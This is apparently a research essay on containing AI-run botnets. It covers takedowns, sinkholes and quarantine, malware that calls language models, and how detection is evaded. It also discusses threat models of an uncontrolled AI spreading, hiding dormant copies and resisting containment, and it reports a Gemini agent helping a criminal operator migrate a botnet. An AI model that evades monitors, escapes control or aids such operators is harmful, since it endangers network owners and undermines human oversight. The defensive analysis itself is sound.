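Hutchins had argued that AI was too expensive for criminals, based on a cost of thousands of dollars per attempt for Mythos Preview. Attacking a harder network now costs around $50, so that argument no longer works for anyone with access to such a model.

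However, criminals may not have that access. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so the results do not apply to the public versions. An operator who wanted to avoid safeguards would probably use an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither got as far as the best closed models.

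If the same lag held for the models that solved Zero Energy, similar open-weight models would appear around the first half of 2027, though AISI warns that its estimate may not apply to the latest jumps in ability. Even if such models did appear, a worm might be unable to run one on the machines it captured, because the leading open-weight models are much larger than the one Guan and colleagues used. An operator could instead run the model on a few rented or stolen servers and send instructions from there, but defenders could target those servers.

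None of these results involved active defenders. In April, AISI noted that its networks had no defensive tools and that models were not penalised for setting off alarms. It planned to add monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, but Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments because of the result.

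The lack of defenders in these tests is a serious limitation for judging re-infection. An agent that takes five hours to cross an undisturbed network might fail if someone kept disconnecting its machines and changing the passwords it had found, or it might notice and find another way. Neither AISI nor Guan and colleagues have published a test that would show which happens.

### What a lasting clean-up would require

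Cleaning machines one at a time is risky when copies of the attacker share what they learn. In the network built by Guan and colleagues, the intended way into five machines was a password reused from elsewhere. Once one copy has found such a password, every other copy can still use it after the machine it came from is cleaned. Defenders would have to replace all the exposed passwords at about the same time as they removed the copies.

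Defenders would also have to find every copy that could still reach a vulnerable machine. Suppose a clean-up has a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 copies in a company's network is then 82%, but the chance of finding all of 1,000 copies is less than one in 10,000. A single company can realistically hope to remove an infection completely, but some copies of a botnet spread across the internet would almost certainly survive.

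Clean-up can work even if some bots survive, depending on whether they can still spread. Other Mirai bots were always scanning the internet, but only 5% of the quarantined customers became infected again within five months. In the simple model's worked example, patching each machine during clean-up cut the infected share from 72% to 18%. An attacker that could find a second way into most patched machines would cancel much of that benefit, but nobody has measured this ability.

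The attacker's skill matters less when an infected machine is disconnected or quarantined, because this works the same way whether the malware got in through a default password, an old flaw or one that an AI has just discovered. It may be the clean-up method that remains most effective against an operator who adapts.

Quarantine depends on detecting the infection and on someone being willing to act. The provider in the Mirai trial relied on a daily list of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation. On a typical day, the list included only about a tenth of the infected customers the researchers could detect by other means. Quarantine is also expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, some complained that they could not work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues concluded that providers' weak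 incentives would make quarantine hard to extend, even though it was the only method they tested that worked.

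## Takedowns and sinkholes against an operator that rebuilds quickly

Cleaning infected machines is slow and depends on millions of owners. A takedown can disable a whole botnet within days without anyone touching those machines. To recover, the operator has to set up new servers and get the bots to connect to them. AI can already set up the servers in minutes, but reconnecting the bots may be impossible if defenders have closed every route by which the bots could find them.

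### Servers and their names

When a botnet depends on one server, defenders can ask the hosting company to switch that server off, or network companies can discard all traffic to its address. Lumen, a large network company, began doing this in October 2025 to Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes. According to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*, the operators were back within hours, but Lumen kept blocking new servers, averaging four or five a day over four months. Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices in mid-October. In January 2026, FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* put Kimwolf and Aisuru, an older botnet from the same operators, at well over two million devices combined. Blocking servers made the botnet harder to run but evidently didn't stop it from growing.

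The operators could replace servers this easily because the bots looked them up by domain name. Defenders can also have the registrar, the company that manages the domain, suspend it or hand it over so that it points to a sinkhole. A new server is then useless unless the bots have another way to find it.

The Kimwolf botnet lost domains twice in December 2025. On 3 February 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version that looks up its servers in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on a blockchain (a public record copied across thousands of computers). CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* explains that this leaves police with no company to serve with an order and no domain record to seize. The bots can read the directory through any of five public services. If all five fail, they contact a server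 through Tor, a network that hides the server's location.

This protects the name, but defenders can still find the servers. Anyone can read the blockchain record, so defenders can learn each new server's address as soon as the bots do. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes reading such a record for related malware and finding five server addresses. Defenders can then block those servers, as Lumen did. They can also cut off a botnet that uses several channels. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes one with four, including a blockchain and the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Defenders cut all four at the same time in May 2026.

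### Conficker's daily list of domains

Operators responded to earlier domain seizures by replacing the single domain name stored in the malware with a formula that turns the date into a long list of names. Each day the bots try names from the new list, and the operator needs to register only one of them. Defenders can run the same formula, since every captured bot contains it, but they have to block every name on the list.

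The first versions of Conficker, the Windows worm whose abandoned bots took years to disappear, generated 250 domain names a day. In February 2009, Microsoft, other companies and the organisations that run internet domains formed a group to register or block the names in advance. Within weeks, the operators responded with a new version that, from 1 April, generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national and other domain endings. Each bot tried 500 of them.

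At $10 per name, buying the whole list would have cost defenders $500,000 a day. They could keep up only because registries around the world agreed to block names without selling them. They also had to check for names that already belonged to legitimate businesses.

The new design also made it harder for the operators to reach their own bots. A bot that tries 500 of 50,000 names has a 1% chance per day of reaching any particular one. If the operators had got one name a day past the defenders, they would have reached 26% of the bots after 30 days and half after 69. Defenders could therefore miss a single name without much damage, but not one every day.

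The domain blockade largely held, but it did not cut the operators off from all their bots. The new version had also added a peer-to-peer channel, which they used in April 2009 to send an update to some of the bots.

GameOver Zeus, the target of a 2014 operation, used both designs. CrowdStrike reports that defenders worked out the formula, sinkholed the future domains and spread a false list of peers through the network. They also had to disable the operator's servers at the same moment, so that he couldn't regain control during the first few hours.

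An AI could write a new formula in seconds, but the operator has to get it to the bots before defenders cut them off, so speed helps the operator most before the takedown. Torpig, another botnet of Conficker's time, was an exception. It mixed popular Twitter topics into its formula, so neither side could know the names far in advance. Both sides had to race each day to register them, and a fast automated operator might win such a race.

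### Sality's peer-to-peer network

Each Sality bot kept a list of "super peers", which were infected machines that any computer on the internet could reach. Every 40 minutes, the bot checked which peers on its list were online. It raised the reputation of those that answered and eventually deleted those that did not.

But a bot never checked whether a peer was really infected. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how defenders exploited this weakness on 31 August 2026. They interfered with the bots' checks on their peers so that bots dropped the genuine super peers, then put sinkholes in their place. They started with the super peers, which carried most of the communication. Most other bots were behind firewalls or home routers and could not be contacted directly, so defenders waited for them to contact a sinkhole and then emptied their peer lists. At the same time, police closed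 the web addresses from which the bots downloaded further malware.

Sality's bots checked that any file sent to them carried the operator's digital signature, so defenders could isolate the bots but presumably could not make them delete the malware. Martin reports that Shadowserver is working with internet providers to find and warn the owners of the infected computers.

Sality's operator could not fix the weakness. The malware spread by attaching itself to program files, so a new version would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet in two. The bots still used essentially the same protocol as 20 years earlier. An AI operator could have written a better protocol quickly, but it would have faced the same problem unless the malware was built to accept updates.

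Even a better protocol would not necessarily keep defenders out. If bots accept only peers that hold a secret key, defenders can take the key from a captured bot. An operator can slow infiltration, for instance by trusting new peers only after several weeks, but a growing botnet still has to let new machines in.

### What Sality's long life means for containment

Sality's 23-year run doesn't show that peer-to-peer botnets are close to unstoppable, because it had the same weaknesses throughout. *P2PWNED*, a 2013 study by Christian Rossow and colleagues of all 11 peer-to-peer botnets then active, rated Sality and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus as highly resilient to sinkholes. Defenders sinkholed Zeus the next year and stopped Sality with the same general technique 12 years after that.

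The takedown was delayed partly because it was difficult. Tillmann Werner, one of Rossow's co-authors and a CrowdStrike researcher, called the Sality operation the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to Martin. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, adds that police work on the case began in 2017. Sality also probably wasn't a priority, because its main scheme of the past eight years did very little damage compared with large ransomware gangs. CrowdStrike estimates that the scheme, which redirected cryptocurrency payments, stole at least $150,000.

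Sality infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime, according to Kapko, but controlled only a little over 15,000 at the end. Nobody had taken it down before then, so most of the decline must have come from antivirus software, clean-up and people replacing old computers. This containment kept Sality small but did not end it, and its operator hardly had to adapt.

### How long takedowns last

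The takedown of Emotet in January 2021 was unusually thorough. Police in several countries seized hundreds of servers, then used Emotet's own update system to send the bots a file that deleted the malware in April. Emotet came back in November. Its operators started again without the old bots, helped by another botnet, TrickBot, which installed a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled. By March 2022, Lumen had counted about 130,000 bots, less than a tenth of the 1.6 million before the takedown.

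In a more recent case, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets on 19 March 2026. The botnets' largest attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the Justice Department. Bitsight, which had been recording the orders sent to Aisuru's bots, saw them fall from an average of 1,559 attack commands a day to zero.

The operators reacted immediately. In the week of 24 March, Bitsight counted 123 new server addresses, compared with an average of 31 a week before the takedown. But it recorded no attacks. The domain the bots used to find the servers stopped working around 27 March, after its registrar suspended it. Aisuru did not return until 15 April, with new malware and a new domain. It then averaged 521 attack commands a day, about a third of its earlier rate, and repeatedly stopped for several days.

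The 123 servers show that new servers are of little use when the bots can't find them. But Bitsight counted orders, so its figures don't measure how many bots the operators had lost. Some of the silence may also be due to the time Bitsight needed to find the new malware.

| Botnet | What defenders did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimwolf, from October 2025 | Blocked more than 550 servers as they appeared | Operators restored service within hours |
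| Kimwolf, December 2025 | Took its domains twice | New version with a blockchain directory by February |
| Aisuru, March 2026 | Seized servers and suspended the domain | About three weeks of silence, then a third of the earlier attacks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Seized servers and deleted the malware from the bots | Return after ten months on newly infected machines |
| Sality, August 2026 | Isolated the bots from each other | Operator lost control of the bots but is still free |

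Broadly as expected, the operators recovered fastest when they lost only servers and slowest when they lost the bots. Five cases are too few to prove this, and the botnets differed in other ways.

*Beheading Hydras*, a 2013 study by Yacin Nadji and colleagues, analysed several past takedowns and found that some had no significant long-term effect. It also examined 45 active botnets and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them entirely by taking all of their domain names. Blockchain directories make that conclusion less reliable today.

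A takedown can also succeed against one botnet while helping another, because the vulnerable machines and the demand are still there. FastNetMon reports that Aisuru expanded to fill the gap when police disrupted a rival, RapperBot, in August 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that NetNut, a proxy service that ran on a botnet called Popa and was seized in July, had gained customers when its largest competitor was taken down.

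### A botnet moved in six minutes

The best evidence on AI comes from the small Gemini-run botnet discovered in July 2026. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, a TrendAI report from the security company Trend Micro, analyses 200 records of sessions between the botnet's Russian-speaking operator and Google's command-line agent. The botnet was eight computers in a dental clinic. Firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block its connections, so the operator decided to move it to a new server with a different design.

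The operator gave the agent a short written guide and told it in Russian to study the migration. The agent prepared the software, installed it on the new server, fixed two connection errors and had everything running six minutes later. When the operator returned from a break, the agent reported that no bots had connected. It worked out that Cloudflare, a company that relays internet traffic, was dividing the bots' connections between the old server and the new one. The operator switched off the old server, and all the bots were back two hours and 40 minutes after the start.

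So the six minutes is how long it took to build a server. There had been no takedown, so it doesn't show how quickly the agent could recover from one. The bots apparently found the new server because it shared a working address with the old one. If defenders had seized that address, the agent could have built the server just as quickly without regaining control of the bots.

TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but lose much of their impact when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond. This is true for some takedowns. Suppose defenders keep blocking a botnet's servers while the bots can still find each replacement. If the operator runs one server at a time, the botnet is online for a share of the time equal to

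*b*/(*b* + *c*)

where *b* is how long defenders take to find and block a server and *c* is how long the operator takes to replace it. If defenders need a day, cutting the replacement time from three hours to six minutes raises this share only from 89% to 99.6%. If defenders need an hour, it rises from 25% to 91%. Fast rebuilding would therefore spoil fast blocking, but human operators already get round slow blocking without AI.

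When the bots can't find the new server, the operator has to infect machines again. In the simple model, a botnet growing at 10% a day needs 46 days to recover from losing 99% of its bots. Building the server in six minutes instead of a day would shorten that by one day. AI would have to speed up infection to make a real difference. In the records, the operator asked the agent for a program that would spread by itself through a network, but the agent refused and he gave up. An open-weight model without safeguards might not have refused.

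### ARTEX after its withdrawal

ARTEX is a framework that uses language models to break into computer systems. Its developer removed the code from GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 8 October 2026, after security companies had linked it to attacks by state-aligned hackers. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that between June and late November, researchers found 8,427 web consoles for operating ARTEX, 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

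The developer withdrew the code voluntarily, and nobody seized any servers. Copies were already circulating, and an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Publicity may also have attracted new users. The case shows that withdrawing a program after it has spread does very little, which is a problem for anyone hoping to recall an open-weight model or an attack tool built on one.

The console count is much weaker evidence about botnets, because it covers only control panels and not captured machines. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional security testers. The count is based on internet addresses, so a console that moves is counted twice, and half of the consoles stayed online for no more than eight days. The Hacker News adds that ARTEX's agents can replace a blocked address within minutes. This would help an operator keep attacking, but not regain bots that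 now connect to a sinkhole.

### When the bots need no orders

All of these takedowns work by separating bots from their operator, so they depend on the bots being useless on their own. Sality's bots nearly were, because they could do little new without instructions. An AI agent on a captured machine could choose its own targets and keep operating, so losing central control might not disrupt a network of such agents much.

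Defenders would then have to cut off whatever the agents need to keep working. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI outside human control would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The first three matter most for a botnet.

**Machines that can run the model.** If 100,000 hijacked cameras and routers rely on 200 GPU servers to run the model, defenders have 200 urgent targets. Those servers are mostly in data centres, where someone pays for the electricity and may notice the extra load. In the main runs by Guan and colleagues, all the worm's copies depended on the machine where the run had started. The agent that Symantec found in October avoids relying on one machine by using many exposed AI systems, but their owners can close off access. The machines running the model are probably the best target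 for now, but they will become a less useful one as capable models shrink enough to run on ordinary computers.

Agents that exchange stolen passwords and divide up targets need a channel to communicate. Defenders could join it from a captured machine, as they joined Sality's network, to read the agents' messages or feed them false information. Cutting the channel would not stop the agents, but it would slow them down because each would repeat work that others had done.

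**Money and hosting accounts.** An agent that rents servers needs a way to pay and an account, which the hosting company can close. Most human criminals also have to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which exposes them to exchanges and the police. An AI could pay for servers in cryptocurrency and never convert it. If it ran entirely on hijacked machines, it would not need to pay for servers, and defenders would have to rely on the machines' owners to clean them up.

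Gruetzemacher argues that containment must be followed by removal, because an AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when defenders relax. For a similar reason, defenders have to keep Sality's sinkholes running until owners have cleaned their machines.

### What arrests can and cannot do

Arrests have sometimes stopped operators who kept rebuilding after takedowns. Microsoft took down the spam botnet Waledac in 2010 and the first version of its successor, Kelihos, in 2011, but more versions of Kelihos followed. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies Pyotr Levashov as the main figure behind Waledac, Kelihos and the earlier Storm botnet. He could keep building botnets until his arrest in 2017, which removed the person with the skills, contacts and motive to do it.

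Even when a botnet's operator is a person, an arrest isn't always possible and may not stop the botnet. No one has publicly identified Sality's operator. In May 2026, authorities arrested a Canadian they accuse of running Kimwolf, but Bitsight saw the botnet scanning for new devices in June and July. Either someone else had taken over or he had not been running it alone.

AI would make it easier for someone else to take over a botnet after an arrest. The instructions for the dental clinic botnet are in three text files, four pages when printed, and another person could give them to another agent. An agent that can run the botnet unsupervised might keep running it while its owner is in custody, for as long as its servers and accounts stay open. The arrest would still remove the person who decides what the botnet is for and collects the money.

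If an AI acts for itself, investigators have nobody to arrest. They also have no operator who could become a source, as Mirai's creators did for the FBI. Prosecutors could still charge people who knowingly supply the AI with servers or money. Investigators may also find better records than human criminals leave, since agents tend to log what they do. TrendAI's account of the clinic botnet is accurate to the minute because of such logs.

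### Last-resort measures

If an AI had spread around the world and threatened people on a large scale, governments might consider much more drastic steps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three steps that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, and data centres might be among the better-protected buildings. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

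Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very difficult, since it was built to work around failures. One way is to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States. But stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead, as it could if individual domains were seized. Another way is for the largest network companies to withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Physically shutting down the internet would mean disconnecting more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer stresses that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

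The last option is to release other software against the AI. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer considers such tools more promising, partly because defenders could run them on whole data centres while the AI had to use whatever machines it could find. But nobody has built them, and they could get out of control themselves.

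Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so prevention and advance planning matter most. An AI-run botnet might still be stopped, however. He left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting the power to particular data centres, because they lack global reach, but these are the measures most likely to work against a botnet whose models run on a limited number of servers. He also assumed an extremely capable AI that could survive without human maintenance, which goes far beyond any botnet seen so far.

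Choosing a response also depends on knowing who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested this, run four times with different groups, including current and former senior US officials. Participants played the president's national security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption around the world. At first they did not know who was behind the attack, but a week later in the scenario they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out.

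If China was behind the attack, the participants wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China as quickly as possible to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China could have destroyed the cooperation they needed. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed. Because the participants were reacting to an invented crisis, their views are better evidence of how governments might hesitate than of what would work.

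One advantage of botnet takedowns is that blocking a server or sinkholing a domain works the same way whether the operator is a criminal, a state or an AI. Defenders isolated Sality's bots without publicly naming anyone, but they needed help from authorities in several countries. In a crisis like the one in the exercise, a false accusation could deprive them of that help when they most needed to act quickly.

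## Changing code, patience and the chance of being detected

Defenders can do little against a botnet until somebody notices it. An operator can delay detection by changing the malware so that defenders don't recognise it, or by spreading it slowly enough to attract little attention. Malware has changed its own code since the 1990s, so AI adds less there than is often reported. Spreading slowly means infecting fewer machines in the same time. An operator who relies on AI also leaves traces that Mirai never did.

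### Recognising malware by its form or its behaviour

The older method of detecting malware relies on signatures. When analysts find a new malicious program, they pick out a signature that identifies it, such as a sequence of bytes that no legitimate program contains. Antivirus software then checks the files on each customer's computer against a long list of signatures. The check is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but it finds only malware that somebody has already analysed, or close variants of it.

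Polymorphic code exploits this weakness. Typically, each copy scrambles the main part of the program with a different key and carries a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Two copies may have almost no bytes in common, even though they do the same thing. A virus called 1260 worked this way in 1990, and within about two years virus writers could attach a ready-made "mutation engine" to their own programs. Antivirus companies responded by looking for the unscrambling routine, or by running suspicious files in a simulated computer until the hidden part appeared. Hutchins says polymorphic code is also one of the services criminals can buy.

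Behavioural detection identifies malware by what it does rather than by what its code looks like. Security software may raise an alarm when a program reads stored passwords, encrypts thousands of files within minutes or contacts hundreds of unfamiliar addresses. Changing the code helps much less here, because the malware still has to do these things to be useful, just as a bot looking for victims still has to probe other machines.

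The drawback is false alarms. If a company's computers produce a million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts face 1,000 false alarms a day. Hutchins writes on MalwareTech that companies that switch on every alert overwhelm their security teams, and the backlog gives attackers more than enough time. Other companies leave their products on the default settings and miss even unsophisticated intrusions.

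Two experiments give some idea of how well AI can disguise malware. In 2024, Unit 42 had a language model repeatedly rewrite malicious web scripts without changing what they did. The company's own detector, a machine-learning model that judges scripts by their code, then classed them as harmless 88% of the time. In 2025, Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank trained a small open-weight model to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a product that also watches behaviour. It succeeded about 8% of the time. The experiments used different malware and different products, so behavioural detection may explain only part of the gap. Even an 8% success rate is a concern, because an attacker needs only one version that works.

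Disguise matters less for botnets made of routers and cameras, because hardly any of these devices run antivirus software. Defenders mostly recognise infections on them from network traffic, as they did with Mirai's scans. This may be partly why the Mirai group that changed its malware fastest gained so little from doing so. Changing code is more useful against automatic network filters like those Moore and colleagues simulated.

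### Malware that calls a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first malware that Google had seen calling a language model while it ran. One example, PROMPTFLUX, comes closest to polymorphic code written by AI. One version instructs Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. But the developer was apparently still testing it. Google found that the developer had switched off a self-updating function, and saw no sign that the program could break into a device. Google also disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

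Rewriting once an hour is slow compared with a 1990s mutation engine, which gives every copy a new form as it spreads. Hutchins makes a similar point about language models in general, writing that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". An operator who only wants variety could have a model write the variants in advance, so the bots would never need to contact a model.

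Calling a model makes more sense when the malware has to work out what to do. Google calls PROMPTSTEAL the first such malware it has observed in live operations. It pretends to be an image generator while it queries an open-weight model for Windows commands that collect documents and information about the computer. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Russian military hackers used it against Ukrainian targets. The commands do not appear in the malware, so no signature can match them there, but behavioural detection can catch them when the computer runs them.

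| Malware | What the model supplies | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting files | In use against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Help in finding passwords and keys, from AI tools already on the victim's computer | In use |
| PromptLock | Scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files | University project |
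| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes on an Android phone | None found in Google's app store |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | The choice of the next action | No confirmed use |

PromptLock is the best known of these. Researchers at New York University's engineering school built it as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. PromptLock shows that a model can write the working parts of ransomware during an attack.

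Google's later assessments are cautious. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* attributes HONESTCUE to one person or a small group with limited skills, and reports that experimental AI techniques had produced no "revolutionary paradigm shifts". The May 2026 edition still describes AI-aided disguise as often experimental.

The May edition also describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used against Ukrainian organisations. Their developers used a model to write harmless filler that would hide the malicious code. The filler was clumsy. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, and comments in CANFAIL's code identify the blocks that do nothing. In another case, Google concluded that AI had helped criminals write an exploit for a zero-day, partly because the code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style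 explanations. Defenders can use these signs for now, but a careful developer could avoid them, and better models may stop leaving them.

### What an AI operator cannot easily hide

An operator who uses a company's model reveals a lot to that company. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign more widely. Google can't close an account when malware uses an open-weight model hosted elsewhere, as PROMPTSTEAL does. Axios reports that Google was closely watching the use of open-weight models in malware.

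CLOSEDQUORUM relies on AI companies even more. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as Windows malware, found by Cisco's research group Talos, that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It has no control server of its own for police to seize. Instead, up to four commercial models vote on its next action, and the malware carries out whichever gets the most votes. Talos did not see the whole process work, because the public version contained only placeholder account keys. Each AI company could close the account that the malware uses. PROMPTSPY's designers seem to have expected such closures, because its operators can send it new keys for Gemini.

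An operator can avoid AI companies by running a model on captured machines, but this is also hard to hide. A model small enough for a single GPU might take up 20 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, copying it to a new machine takes about 27 minutes, and copying a 500-gigabyte model takes 11 hours. CLOSEDQUORUM, which uses models that run on their makers' servers, is a 16.4-megabyte file and would take just over a second to copy.

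A running model keeps the GPU busy, uses electricity and slows down the owner's work. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged ROME's mining in a similar situation. The other bots also have to communicate with the machine that runs the model, and it is very unusual for a security camera to suddenly start a long exchange of messages with a GPU server.

Failed attempts are probably the most common trace. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, written by Justin Elze in November 2026, argues that AI attack frameworks get results through the number and breadth of their attempts, without needing new exploits. Guan and colleagues note that small models tend to retry an exploit that has already failed, which leaves more traces. About two thirds of their worm's attempts failed, and a monitored network might have recorded many of them.

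Attacks outside the laboratory show the same pattern. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's conclusion that attackers' AI frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. One of them, the tool that turns patches into exploits, ran on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), CISA said in its 30 November alert that such frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the flaws they target. Existing behavioural alarms should therefore still work, but they will go off more often because attackers can try more organisations and more ways in.

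Google's reports cover only the operations that somebody caught, so they would miss a quieter operator. Many of these traces, such as a busy graphics card or a long upload, also go unnoticed on home networks, where usually nobody checks for them. They are more likely to be noticed in data centres, which hold most of the machines able to run a large model.

### What patience gains and costs

An operator who wants to avoid attention can spread more slowly. A botnet that grows by a share g per day and stays hidden for T days multiplies by

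(1 + g)ᵀ

A botnet that grows 20% a day and is found after ten days has grown to about six times its original size, compared with about 52 times for one that grows 2% a day and is found after 200 days. Growing slowly therefore seems to produce a much larger botnet, provided that it delays detection for long enough. The slower botnet has to stay hidden for 92 days just to match the faster one.

But owners patch their machines during those 200 days, even if they have never heard of the botnet. Suppose they patch half of the vulnerable machines every 43 days, and the botnet's growth rate falls in proportion to the share still unpatched. Suppose also that nobody cleans any infected machine, which favours the operator.

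| Growth before discovery | No patching | Patching, one exploit | Patching, new exploit every 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a day, found after 10 days | 6.2 times | 5.4 times | 5.4 times |
| 2% a day, found after 200 days | 52 times | 3.3 times | 18 times |

With a single exploit, patching removes most of the patient operator's gain, while the fast operator loses very little. New exploits restore part of that gain, so an AI that could supply them regularly would make patience more attractive. The last column assumes that each new exploit makes every patched machine vulnerable again, which real exploits almost never do. Each new exploit also gives defenders something else to detect.

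The calculation assumes a fixed date of discovery, but that date may depend on how many machines the operator attacks. If each break-in has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the botnet, the chance of staying hidden is 37% after 10,000 break-ins and about one in 22,000 after 100,000. Those chances are the same whether the break-ins take a week or a year, so slowing down helps only if it makes each break-in less conspicuous. It probably does to some extent, because sudden bursts of activity attract attention, but nobody seems to have measured how much for an AI-run botnet.

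A fast operator may not need to hide. Mirai had tens of thousands of bots about four weeks before the first public reports. Hutchins writes that even after the first alert, many companies take days to remove the attacker, because several departments have to agree on what to do. The delay is often much longer for botnets on home devices, where nobody is responsible for responding.

The most patient strategy is to capture machines and then leave them idle. An idle bot gives behavioural detection almost nothing to detect, and if the code is polymorphic, signatures may miss it too. But the network still shrinks as owners replace, reset or reinstall their machines. If 100,000 dormant machines decline by 3% a month, about 69,000 are left after a year and half are gone after 23 months. If they declined as fast as the abandoned Conficker botnet did, about 63,000 would be left after a year. A botnet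 built on malware like Mirai, which disappears when a device restarts, would shrink much faster.

A reserve of 69,000 machines is still large and could restart a botnet after a takedown, which is the danger Gruetzemacher sees in dormant copies of an AI. However, a criminal earns nothing from idle machines, and an AI gets no computing power from them. Rivals may also take over the machines first. According to Markovic, the exposed server that Google examined held scripts for removing other attackers' access to websites. And the operator needs a working channel to wake the bots, which defenders may have closed during the wait.

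An operator could combine the two approaches by building the botnet quietly and then attacking at full speed. The attack would reveal the bots, though, and the botnet would be smaller than one that had spread quickly for the same length of time without being caught. Better models would ease the trade-off between speed and stealth, because fewer failed attempts leave fewer traces at any speed, and Google expects attackers' AI frameworks to become stealthier. But even if the AI never failed, each machine it captured would be another place where someone could discover the botnet, so an operator cannot get the full benefit of both.

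## Whether defenders' AI restores the balance

Defenders have AI too, but to defend against a botnet they have to find a flaw, fix it, install the fix on the affected machines, detect the attacks that still get through and respond to them. AI has made finding and fixing flaws much faster. It has helped less with the later steps, which depend on people accepting interruptions and on somebody maintaining each machine.

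### Finding and fixing flaws

The clearest controlled test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, finished in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven finalist teams entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. According to DARPA, the systems together found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, at an average of about 45 minutes and $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

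The 86% figure includes every flaw that at least one team found, so a single system would have missed more. Planted flaws are also probably easier to repair than many real ones, because someone made them by altering working code.

Google's CodeMender, an agent announced in October 2025, traces a flaw to its cause, writes a patch and tests whether the program still behaves as it should. In the first six months, Google contributed 72 of its fixes to open-source projects after people had reviewed each one.

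By late 2026, software makers were fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

AI companies also give some defenders early or special access to strong models, through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet. This lets defenders search their own software for flaws before criminals have models as good. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, so defenders have roughly that long to find a flaw, fix it and get the patch installed.

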